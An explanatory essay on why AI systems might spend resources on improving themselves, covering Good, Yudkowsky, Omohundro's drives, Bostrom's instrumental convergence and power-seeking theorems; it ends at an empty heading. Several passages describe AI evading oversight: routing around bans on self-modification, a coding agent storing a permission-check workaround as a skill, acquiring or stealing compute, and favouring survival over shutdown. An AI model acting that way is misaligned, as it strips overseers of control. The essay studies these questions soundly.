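# Why an AI system might spend resources on improving itself

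## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or builds a new system, in a way that raises capability. People discussed the idea decades before any machine could attempt it, and some forms of it are now routine engineering. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, revise their own drafts, train on data they generated and rewrite parts of the software around them. An hour of computation spent building a better tool can't be spent on the job the tool is for. So a person or a system has to make an allocation decision: how much to spend on the task and how much on self-improvement.

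A company might run a program to fix bugs in its billing software. The program is an agent because it observes its situation (error reports, test results), acts, observes what happened, and repeats until some stopping condition holds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses that loop to distinguish agents from other systems. Under this distinction, a language model is an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when it just answers one question.

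The agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, which might be billing software without errors. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it serves the final goal, such as getting access to a test server that it needs to check its fixes. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy the final goal. Suppose the rule gives one point per bug fixed and subtracts ten for each fix that breaks something else. Twelve fixes with one breakage then score 2, which is worse than five clean fixes, which score 5. Hardly any current agents contain such an explicit rule, but theorists use it as an idealisation to describe preferences exactly. Resources are whatever the agent can spend, chiefly time, computation, data and money. Capability is how well it achieves goals across a stated range of tasks with given resources. If it used to fix 40 of 100 typical bugs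 on a day's computing budget and now fixes 60 on the same budget, it has become more capable, at least at fixing bugs.

Self-modification is a wider term than self-improvement. It covers any change a system makes to a part of itself that shapes its later behaviour, and many such changes are useless or harmful. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as getting better relative to some evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. A poor evaluator lets poor changes pass. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts only durable changes, so an agent that keeps working notes during a task and loses them at the end has adapted without improving itself.

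In recursive self-improvement, each gain must also make the next one easier to find. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next improvement. An agent that memorises the layout of a billing database fails this test because it fixes bugs faster but is no better at finding further improvements.

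### Origin of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote several times about machines designing better machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described people having a good enough machine design a better one, with an "explosion" to follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He gave 1978 as his guess for the date. Most later writers quote Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An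 "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Quotations often omit Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In Good's account, people ask a machine for a design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, moved the work inside a single program. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The redesigned system then redesigns itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished this "strong" self-improvement from a "weak" kind. His example of the weak kind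 is human culture, in which accumulated knowledge made further knowledge easier to get while the brain stayed the same. Because of this difference, he concluded, the roughly exponential growth of culture sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on how fast a seed AI would improve. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) returns to Good's word "unquestionably", which many people had disputed by then. A machine that can design a better machine leads to an explosion only if the gains are large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers for the premise this needs, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

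### Routes to self-improvement

Good and Yudkowsky had no working system to describe, but present agents have known parts. In their survey, Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the neural network's weights, the numbers that training sets, and Σ is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the network. The survey divides the field into model improvement, which changes θ and holds Σ fixed, and scaffold improvement, which does the reverse.

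Retraining the weights usually works indirectly. The agent's runs produce attempted solutions, critiques and labels, and an outside training procedure uses this material to adjust the weights. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slow and computationally intensive, with stable effects across many tasks. A network can also edit its own weights directly, and they trace work on networks that learn to do this back to the early 1990s. Changes to weights can also be temporary. Chen and colleagues include test-time training, which adjusts weights while the system is in use and whose effects last only for a session.

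Rewriting the scaffold is more direct, because the agent can make the change through its own actions. It edits its instructions or control code, and the next task runs on the new version. STOP, a system described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, modifies its scaffold but leaves the underlying language model unchanged. According to Ren and colleagues, scaffold changes are typically faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context than changes to weights, but they can still alter behaviour considerably. They can also last, and Chen and colleagues note that they accumulate indefinitely.

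In this scheme, adding tools or memory counts as changing the scaffold, but it can happen during ordinary work and often takes few resources. The bug-fixing agent writes a script that reproduces billing errors and saves it to use in every later task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful case, in which a coding agent gets past a permission check with a workaround, stores the workaround as a reusable skill and earns a high score with it. A model that later trains on the agent's work may then inherit the shortcut. If it does, the shortcut is in the model's weights, and deleting the stored skill may no longer remove it.

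Obtaining more computation falls outside the pair (θ, Σ). Gong and colleagues add a separate term for the computing hardware, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists buying or stealing access to more hardware alongside rewriting software. Extra computation can help even if nothing else changes. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which using computation for revision and search when answering could beat using it for a larger model. A system that does more only because it has more machines is no more capable *for given resources*. Still, it seems fair to count obtaining computation as self-improvement if the computation is used to make one of the other changes, or if one counts the hardware as part of the system. In both cases the machines cost money for as long as the system uses them, while a good edit to a prompt is a one-time cost.

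The remaining route is for an existing system to build or train a successor, wholly or partly. This is likely to be the most expensive route when it means training a large model from scratch, and the successor may replace the existing system. Good wrote in 1962 that a "selfish" machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Whether a retrained system counts as a successor is partly a matter of naming, since a laboratory can give the same network a new version number after every round of training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure rather than a single machine, and asks anyone who claims to have seen it to specify where people are involved and how much they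 do.

### Who makes the decision

Suppose the bug-fixing agent stops halfway through its backlog to write a testing tool because it expects the tool to save time later. The system itself has then decided how to allocate resources. Most of the theoretical literature is based on this kind of case.

In a search procedure, by contrast, the designers write a loop that generates variants of an agent, scores each one on a test, keeps the good ones and repeats. A language model may write every variant, and may do it very well, but it did not choose to work on self-improvement. The designers made that choice when they wrote the loop, and they also set the number of rounds and the standard for a good variant.

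The organisation that owns the system sets the budget, decides whether to run the loop at all, and chooses whether the result goes to customers.

These roles can mix within one system. The notation of Gong and colleagues helps to separate them by splitting each round of improvement into proposing candidate changes, selecting among them and committing the selected one. An agent can propose all the changes without selecting any of them. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, built around 1980, generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. But Ren and colleagues repeat an old criticism by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their co-authors, that the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

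Chen and colleagues provide the best available count for present systems. They sorted 1,250 papers partly by who validates an improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. A closed-loop system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the papers fall in the human-on-the-loop group. *CARE* (2026) describes a typical example, a customer-service agent in commercial use. The agent reviews its past work, traces its errors and trains its models automatically, but a new version reaches production only after it passes evaluation and deployment gates.

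So in most present systems the organisation decides how to allocate resources and leaves the details to a procedure its engineers wrote, and the agent decides fairly little. This is an inference from the survey, which recorded who checks a change, not who chose to spend resources on it. The survey is also a sample of papers, most of them from 2026, and by its own account it covers the practice of the leading laboratories only through what they publish. One laboratory's published account points the same way. In an essay that Chen and colleagues summarise, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck.

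### Capability as a means and capability as the objective

Two AI systems can go through the same upgrades for different reasons. One might do so because greater capability helps it achieve some other goal, and the other because greater capability is the objective it was assigned.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, improves its capabilities only as a means to an end. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but it adopts a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward, which can be for anything. If a faster algorithm would not increase that reward, the machine leaves its code alone. The same holds for the bug-fixing agent. Suppose each bug takes an hour to fix, and spending ten hours on better tools would halve that time. With 100 bugs waiting, building the tools cuts the total from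 100 hours to 60. With ten bugs waiting, it raises the total from 10 hours to 15, so an agent whose only goal is to finish the backlog quickly should not build them.

No such calculation limits a system whose objective is capability itself. Yudkowsky's seed AI is an example, since he described its whole purpose as attaining greater-than-human intelligence. Many self-improving programs in the recent literature are also examples, on a far smaller scale. Gong and colleagues cite a coding agent that revises its own control code, with higher reported benchmark scores. Its task was to raise the score, a measurable proxy for the capability its designers want, so it did not have to discover for itself that capability is useful.

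A program that improves itself on instruction shows that a method works and what resources it requires, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an agent with a different job would try to improve itself unprompted. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued, under the name "basic AI drives", that nearly any goal gives a system reason to become more capable. His argument concerns capability as a means to other goals, so no benchmark result from a system built to improve itself can confirm it.

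Whether capability is an objective or a means can also depend on whose goal one is asking about. Suppose a company that wants revenue sets up a search procedure and gives it a benchmark score to raise. The procedure's objective is capability, which the company wants as a means to revenue, so the company will stop paying for the search when better scores no longer bring in customers.

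## Why would a system with some other goal want to become more capable?

The bug-fixing agent has no use for capability except to fix bugs, yet it should stop to build better tools when its backlog is long enough. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom hold that similar reasoning applies to systems with almost any final goal. Neither of them numbers the steps, but the argument needs five premises:

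1. The system compares possible futures by how well they satisfy its final goal, and acts to bring about the better ones.
2. A more capable version of the system would achieve more of that goal.
3. The system can obtain an improvement at a cost it can bear.
4. Enough work remains for the improvement to repay its cost.
5. The final goal survives the change.

If all five premises are true, the system has an instrumental reason to improve itself. Other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the system's final goal includes obeying an order not to change its own code. The argument may not apply to every system. Although the premises don't specify a particular goal, whether a system meets them depends on what its goal is and how much time it has.

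### Omohundro's chess robot

*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a rational agent, a concept Omohundro took from economics. The agent lists its possible actions, works out the consequences of each, including distant ones, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Everything such an agent does takes space, time, matter or energy, so if its goal benefits from more resources, it also benefits from using the ones it has more efficiently. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four resulting "drives", toward efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources and creativity. The efficiency drive accounts for most of the self-improvement and also yields his "resource balance principle", a rule for dividing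 resources among a system's parts.

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. A better search algorithm would let it find stronger moves on the same hardware, so it has a reason to improve its algorithms. It also has a reason to get more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. The robot spends resources on discovering and installing a more efficient algorithm once, then benefits in every later game. An early improvement helps in more games than a late one, so Omohundro expects such systems to make these improvements quickly.

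This holds only if the improvement takes extra resources just once, when it is developed. That is true of a better algorithm but not of a larger neural network that needs more computation for every move. The advice to hurry also holds only if the improvement would not become easier to get by waiting. If someone else is about to publish a better search method, a robot that spends a year inventing its own has wasted most of the year.

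*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system can have them without a programmer putting them in and without feeling anything. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro allows that an agent need not follow a drive that its top-level goals contradict, though it then gives up whatever the drive would have gained. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower sometimes resists. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

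Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, doubts that designers can counteract this drive by forbidding self-modification. He considers denying the system access to its own machine code, or giving it a kind of revulsion at changing itself, but thinks an intelligent system would treat either measure as a problem to solve. It might build a separate agent to do the computations it can't do itself, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify that. He calls preventing self-improvement "a hopeless task", which seems too strong as a general claim. Each workaround takes resources, so a barrier can make an improvement not worth pursuing. And if any result the system gets through an upgraded version of itself, including through a helper it has built, scores low on its final goal, it gains nothing by upgrading. Such a goal may be very hard to write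 without leaving a gap, but that is a different difficulty from the one he describes.

The exceptions that Omohundro discusses at length concern goals. He expects the robot to protect its utility function, because a version of itself that also played checkers would play less chess. In the lecture Omohundro gives three cases where a system would change its utility function anyway:

- The function may refer to itself. A system that scores the future by how long its stored utility function reads zero would do best by setting it to zero.
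- Storing the function may be expensive, in which case the system may delete parts that it expects never to use.
- In a conflict, a system may gain by adding a taste for revenge, even costly revenge, and letting its opponent see it. The threat is then credible. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

Omohundro's 2013 article adds cases in which outside pressure leads a system to change its goal. A very poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones if the alternative is destruction. In these cases and the conflict cases, the system accepts the change because it expects to achieve more of its present goal that way. So the premise that the goal survives is slightly stricter than it needs to be. A system could accept some change to its goal if the improvement were still worth it, judged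 by the old goal.

In his lecture, Omohundro offers everyday support for the argument by mentioning that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his argument on the forum LessWrong, objects that some people don't want to improve themselves, which should either count as evidence against him or show that his idea of self-improvement is too narrow. A commenter attributes their reluctance to constraints that people face but almost no AI would. Human behavior is probably weak evidence for or against the argument, because people seldom have one fixed goal and can't edit their brains.

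### Bostrom on cognitive enhancement

Bostrom treats self-improvement as part of a broader claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Later researchers have tried to make "a wide range" precise by proving theorems. The goals Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Cognitive enhancement means becoming more rational and more intelligent, where intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A more rational and intelligent agent tends to make better decisions, so it is more likely to achieve its final goals. Cognitive enhancement is narrower than becoming more capable, since Bostrom counts algorithms that let a program's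 mental functions run faster on given hardware as better technology.

Bostrom compares cognitive enhancement with gathering information. The standard formula for the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. In the formal models this value can't be negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned, but it can easily be zero. A weather forecast is worth nothing to someone who will carry an umbrella whatever it predicts. By the same reasoning, greater intelligence is worth nothing to an agent if it wouldn't change any of the agent's decisions.

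Bostrom spends much of his discussion on agents that would gain little from more intelligence, or would even prefer less. An agent with reliable expert advice may hardly need its own intelligence. A small language model that can pass every hard question to a larger one at low cost is roughly in this position. Intelligence also takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain. Some agents have final goals that include not knowing certain facts. Others deal with agents that can see what they know or how they think, and might keep themselves simple because those agents would refuse to bargain with something cleverer.

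Omohundro and Bostrom differ most on whether an agent should remove its own irrationalities. Omohundro gives the example of an agent with circular preferences, which prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to travel without ever being better off. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probability can also lose money, because a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for all such weaknesses, including those nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them if this doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom sees no strong general reason to do so. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of checking all its beliefs. Since Omohundro also takes resources into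 account, they disagree mainly about how many resources this usually takes and how much it usually helps. Bostrom's view seems safer for a system with a narrow job, which may never be in a situation where the inconsistency matters.

Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if its final goals are fairly unbounded, meaning roughly that there is always more to achieve, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. By becoming the first, it could gain a decisive advantage and shape the future according to its preferences. Very few agents meet both conditions, but the case is important because so much is at stake.

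### Sorting a list and proving theorems

How much reason a system has to improve itself depends on its task. Two hypothetical agents can both plan ahead and modify themselves. One has to sort a single list of a million names, and the other has to prove as many theorems as it can in ten years.

The sorting agent meets most of the premises. It compares futures by its goal, preferring those in which the list is in order, and sooner rather than later. A more capable version would finish faster. The agent could rewrite its sorting routine with little effort, and a new routine would be unlikely to affect its goal. But if the existing routine needs two seconds, even a perfect replacement can't save more than that, and writing one takes longer. Too little work remains to justify the effort, so that premise fails and the agent should sort the list and stop. If its owner handed it a new list every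 second for a year, the same rewrite could easily be worth a day's work.

An agent with a small task may still do a large amount of work. In a footnote, Bostrom discusses an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be perfectly certain that it made exactly 32 to specification, so it may count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the agent values, and no other action has a higher expected utility, it never has a reason to stop. It may even acquire more resources for further checks. A sorting agent that maximises the probability of a correctly sorted list, and puts no value on time or computation, could behave in the same way. Bostrom's footnote is about resources, but the reasoning seems to carry over to capability, since a better checker would raise the probability of success a little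 further. To limit the work, the people who set the task also have to make the agent weigh the time and resources that continuing would use, or give it a rule for stopping.

The theorem-proving agent has no such natural end to its work. Suppose it proves 100 theorems a month, or 12,000 in ten years, and could stop for six months to redesign its proof search and raise the rate to 120. If it does this at the start, it has 114 months left and proves 13,680 theorems. If it waits five years, the total is 12,480. After seven years, the redesign only breaks even, and starting any later lowers the total. An agent with this goal therefore has a strong reason to improve itself early and none near the end. The gain must also be large enough to make up for the lost time. If the redesign raised the rate only to 105, the agent would prove 11,970 theorems even if it started on the first day, 30 fewer than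 with no redesign.

The argument doesn't establish that the agent can improve itself with the resources it has, which is an empirical question. The agent may already be close to the best that its hardware allows, or the next gain may take five years to find. Whether a more capable version would achieve more of the goal also depends on what counts as a theorem. If every true sum counts, the agent can print "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and so on for ten years. Faster hardware would then help, but deeper mathematical insight would make almost no difference.

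Whether a system keeps its goal after improving itself depends on the kind of change. With a faster search procedure, a theorem-proving system would still aim to prove as many theorems as possible. Retraining the whole network might produce a successor that prefers elegant proofs to numerous ones. Judged by the original goal, that could be worse than not improving. Omohundro (2008) says that many modifications would be bad for a system from its own point of view. The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, goes further and argues that improved AIs would threaten the existence of their unimproved originals.

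### What the argument assumes about the system

Omohundro says in his lecture that neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all come under the same pressures once they are powerful enough. Those pressures depend on whether the system can foresee the effects of changing itself. An ordinary sorting program carries out its instructions without comparing possible futures. A real chess program looks ahead, often many moves, but only at positions on the board. It never considers a rewritten version of itself, so it can't prefer one. Omohundro's robot needs a much wider model of the world, one that includes computers, money and itself. Even an agent with such a model may overlook what would help it. Bostrom expects agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons as they become more intelligent, which is why he mostly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence.

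The system also needs to know enough about itself to tell a good change from a bad one. Omohundro says it needs a precise model of its current design, especially its utility function, and that a system without such a model has a strong reason to build one. But building the model takes resources before it brings any benefit, and the system must already understand itself a little to see that the work might be worthwhile. A current language-model agent can read its scaffold, but its weights have no readable description. The agent may not need a precise model if it can make a copy of itself, change the copy and test it, as many self-improving programs do. Testing is less reliable for goals than for skills, because a copy may score well on every test and still pursue a slightly different goal afterwards.

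Finally, the goal has to concern the future, because an agent spends resources on an improvement now and benefits later. Bostrom states this condition for self-preservation, and it applies equally here. An agent that cares only about its answer to the present question gains nothing from answering next week's questions better. Bostrom also mentions that an agent with a very high discount rate, one that values later results much less than immediate ones, has little reason to invest in technology. If the theorem-proving agent valued each month's theorems half as much as those of the month before, ten years of steady work would be worth about 200 of today's theorems to it. If it began those ten years with the six-month redesign that raises its rate to 120 a month, they would be worth fewer than four.

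## Has it been proved that most goals favour gaining capability?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued, without a mathematical proof, that almost any goal gives a system reason to become more capable. They had no way of counting goals, so "almost any" was a judgement. Since 2016 other researchers have built mathematical models in which such claims can be proved, and in some of these models they can count the goals that support a claim and those that don't. The theorems are mostly about acquiring resources and keeping options open. They cover self-improvement only with extra assumptions, and philosophers disagree about how far they apply to the systems developers train.

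### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent takes one action in each region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total.

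Suppose one region is a sunny desert whose state makes no difference to the agent's utility. The agent could build solar panels there that eventually return more energy than they took to build. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch" because it returns everything it borrows and at some point yields extra. They prove that if the plan borrows only resources that would otherwise lie idle, at least one of the agent's best overall plans takes resources from the desert. This result is weak because leaving the desert alone might be just as good. But if the extra energy lets the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the desert, then *every* best plan takes resources from it. The same holds for an agent that cares about the desert, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

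The proofs are short. In this model, extra resources never remove an action, so they can't hurt, and they help whenever the best plan needs them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent doesn't care about a region of ten bits, and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere, it destroys all ten bits or all but one.

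The philosopher David Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising. He argues that an agent that cares nothing for people won't treat them well, just as he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that developers could give a high weight to the region where people live, so that resources would flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly anticipated this, noting that the agent in their toy universe would still rearrange a highly weighted region to suit its own values, which may not be those of the people living there. The theorems don't settle whether developers could write down the right values.

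The model has two limitations as an account of self-improvement. First, it gives a condition under which an agent takes resources, but how many goals meet that condition depends on what resources are good for in a particular universe. Second, it assumes an agent that already finds the best plan, so greater intelligence would be useless to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that "intelligence enhancement" fits the model awkwardly, because their agent stands outside the universe it acts on. They suggest a workaround in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred steps, but more often after it obtains a certain resource. That resource would represent computing power, and the theorems would apply to it as they do to any other resource. They describe such fixes as somewhat ad hoc.

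### Counting goals at a fork

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count goals using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. A reward function, which gives each state a number, represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy collects more reward, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

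In this model, the power of a state is how well an optimal agent can do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward from state s under the best policy for the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per step, which keeps the number finite when γ is close to 1.

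A small example shows how the counting works. An agent at a fork can go left, which leads only to outcome A, or right, where it can choose B, C or D. It stays in whichever outcome it reaches and cares only about which one that is. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties. Going left is best only when A ranks first, which happens in 6 of those rankings because the other three outcomes can come in any of six orders. Going right is best in the remaining 18.

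The same rankings can be used to calculate power. If the outcomes have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, an agent that went left always gets A, which is worth 2.5 on average over the 24 rankings. An agent that went right gets the best of B, C and D, which is worth 4 in 18 rankings and 3 in the other six, so the average is 3.75.

You can also see which side wins without listing the rankings. Take any ranking with A first and swap A with B. The new ranking has B first, so it favours going right. Different rankings stay different after the swap, so at least as many rankings favour right as favour left. Swapping A with C, and A with D, gives two more sets of six rankings that favour right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the options behind one action include a relabelled copy of the options behind another, then, under some conditions on which states the agent can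 reach by other routes, the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as the second is. A permutation reassigns the same rewards to different states.

Their main application is to shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single game-over state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of different situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

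However, the option that gives more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the more powerful state is the better destination for only a third of the reward functions. Self-improvement can also be a detour, as when the bug-fixing agent spends ten hours on tools for a backlog of ten bugs.

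These results cover only optimal policies, in environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the optimality requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if changing some parameter, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six numbers lead to B, although the rule doesn't optimise anything. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes cases ranging from optimal choice, through choices that an agent learns from its environment, to random choice.

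This is closer to how developers make AI systems, since they can train the same kind of network for many different tasks. But the tendency still holds *across* settings, and it doesn't determine which setting a developer will choose. A training method that made agents decline to upgrade themselves, whatever their task, would resemble the rule that always chooses A.

### What self-improvement adds

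If going left at the fork means working with present abilities and going right means improving first, the count is 18 to 6 in favour of improving. That count depends on the unproved assumptions that improving leads to more outcomes, takes no time or resources, and is possible for the agent.

The main model of Turner and colleagues doesn't support the first of these assumptions, because an optimal agent already makes the best possible use of every state. They point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. In an appendix, they therefore also define power relative to the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent can reach two of five final states only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts blindly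 gets 1/2 on average. Once it knows how to reach the three easy states it gets 3/4, and if it learns to reach all five it gets 5/6. Better knowledge therefore increases an agent's power in this sense, but this doesn't yet show that the agent would choose to spend resources on acquiring it.

A penalty for improving first can considerably reduce the share of goals that favour it. In one example, the four outcomes at the fork have independent random rewards, again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and improving first subtracts a fixed amount from the final reward. With no penalty, improving is the better choice for 75% of goals. The share falls to about 50% with a penalty of 0.25 and about 27% with a penalty of 0.5. The exact figures depend on the assumed spread of rewards, but under any bounded spread, a large enough penalty will make not improving the better choice for most goals.

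The agent must also have improvement among its possible actions, which a modeller can simply assume. The theorem on which action is optimal also requires, roughly, that choosing one option rules out the other. But an agent that declines to improve itself today can often do so tomorrow. In that case the theorem doesn't apply directly, and it can't show whether the agent should improve now, later or only if the work turns out to be harder than expected.

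### Do random goals favour it?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests Bostrom's thesis with standard decision theory by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. Such an agent is still biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. According to Thorstad's summary, it is also biased towards keeping its options open, but the list of such biases is short and doesn't include a bias towards power in general.

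Two of these biases can work against each other. Gallow explained in an online discussion of a draft of the paper that if an early action allows more choices later, more plans include it, which makes it more likely. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Self-improvement seems to be a good example. A rewritten agent may be able to do many new things, but its behaviour is harder to predict, especially if nobody has tested the rewrite.

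Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He represents an agent's situation by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. He assumes the agent's goal is random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no goal ruled out, and zero chance of complete indifference. If one option lets the agent bring about everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the option that offers more. For this to apply at the fork, the agent must still be able to reach A after improving. Improving is then at least as good as not improving in all 24 rankings and strictly better in 18.

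He also proves a stronger result for options that expand the agent's abilities in every direction. Suppose an agent can aim for any one of four outcomes, with a 70% chance of getting it and a 10% chance of getting each of the others. An upgrade changes these chances to 85% and 5%. The agent does better with the upgrade whatever it prefers, unless it is indifferent between all four outcomes, and it will accept a small loss or risk to get it. An upgrade to general planning ability may be roughly like this, but one that makes the agent better at proofs and worse at writing would not be.

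Gallow had already objected that if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his definitions don't refer to the agent's own ends and that the results have consequences, such as the willingness to take risks. He treats cognitive self-improvement as extracting more information from existing evidence, so if the agent gives up nothing to get it, it never shrinks the set of things the agent could bring about.

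Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet his conditions, because most actions close off some possibilities. If the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, he can prove only that the agent is *at least as* likely to choose it. He also shows that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options. The thesis predicts more, he argues, about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but a coding agent deciding whether to rewrite a test script is far from having such a chance.

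Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts support the conclusions about danger that people draw from the argument.

### How should one count outcomes?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the counting itself with a thought experiment. It replaces the single shutdown state in Turner's model with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much the same and treat them as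 one. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state.

The same trick works at the fork. If we divide outcome A into four versions that differ only in some trivial detail, there are seven outcomes, four of them on the left, and going left is best in 4/7 of all rankings. Most rankings now favour left because we described the outcomes differently. A count of goals therefore seems to mean little without some reason to divide outcomes one way rather than another.

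This objection doesn't apply to Tarsney's result for options that include everything another option offers. That result doesn't rely on comparing numbers of outcomes, since the agent can still do whatever it could have done before. An upgrade that uses no resources and removes no ability is therefore attractive however one divides the outcomes. The objection still applies to upgrades that use resources or remove abilities.

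### Are trained systems like random draws?

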